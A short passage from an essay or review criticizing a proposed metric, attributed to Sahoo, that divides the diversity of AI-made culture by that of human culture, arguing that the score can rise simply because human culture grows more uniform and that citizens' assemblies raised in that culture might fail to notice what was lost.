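Another of Sahoo's formulas divides the diversity of AI-made culture by the diversity of human culture, with the score capped at 1. The score can therefore improve because human culture has become more uniform. Sahoo recognizes this and says that citizens' assemblies would then have to reset the standard. But by that time, the assembly members might have grown up in the more uniform culture and not notice what had been lost.
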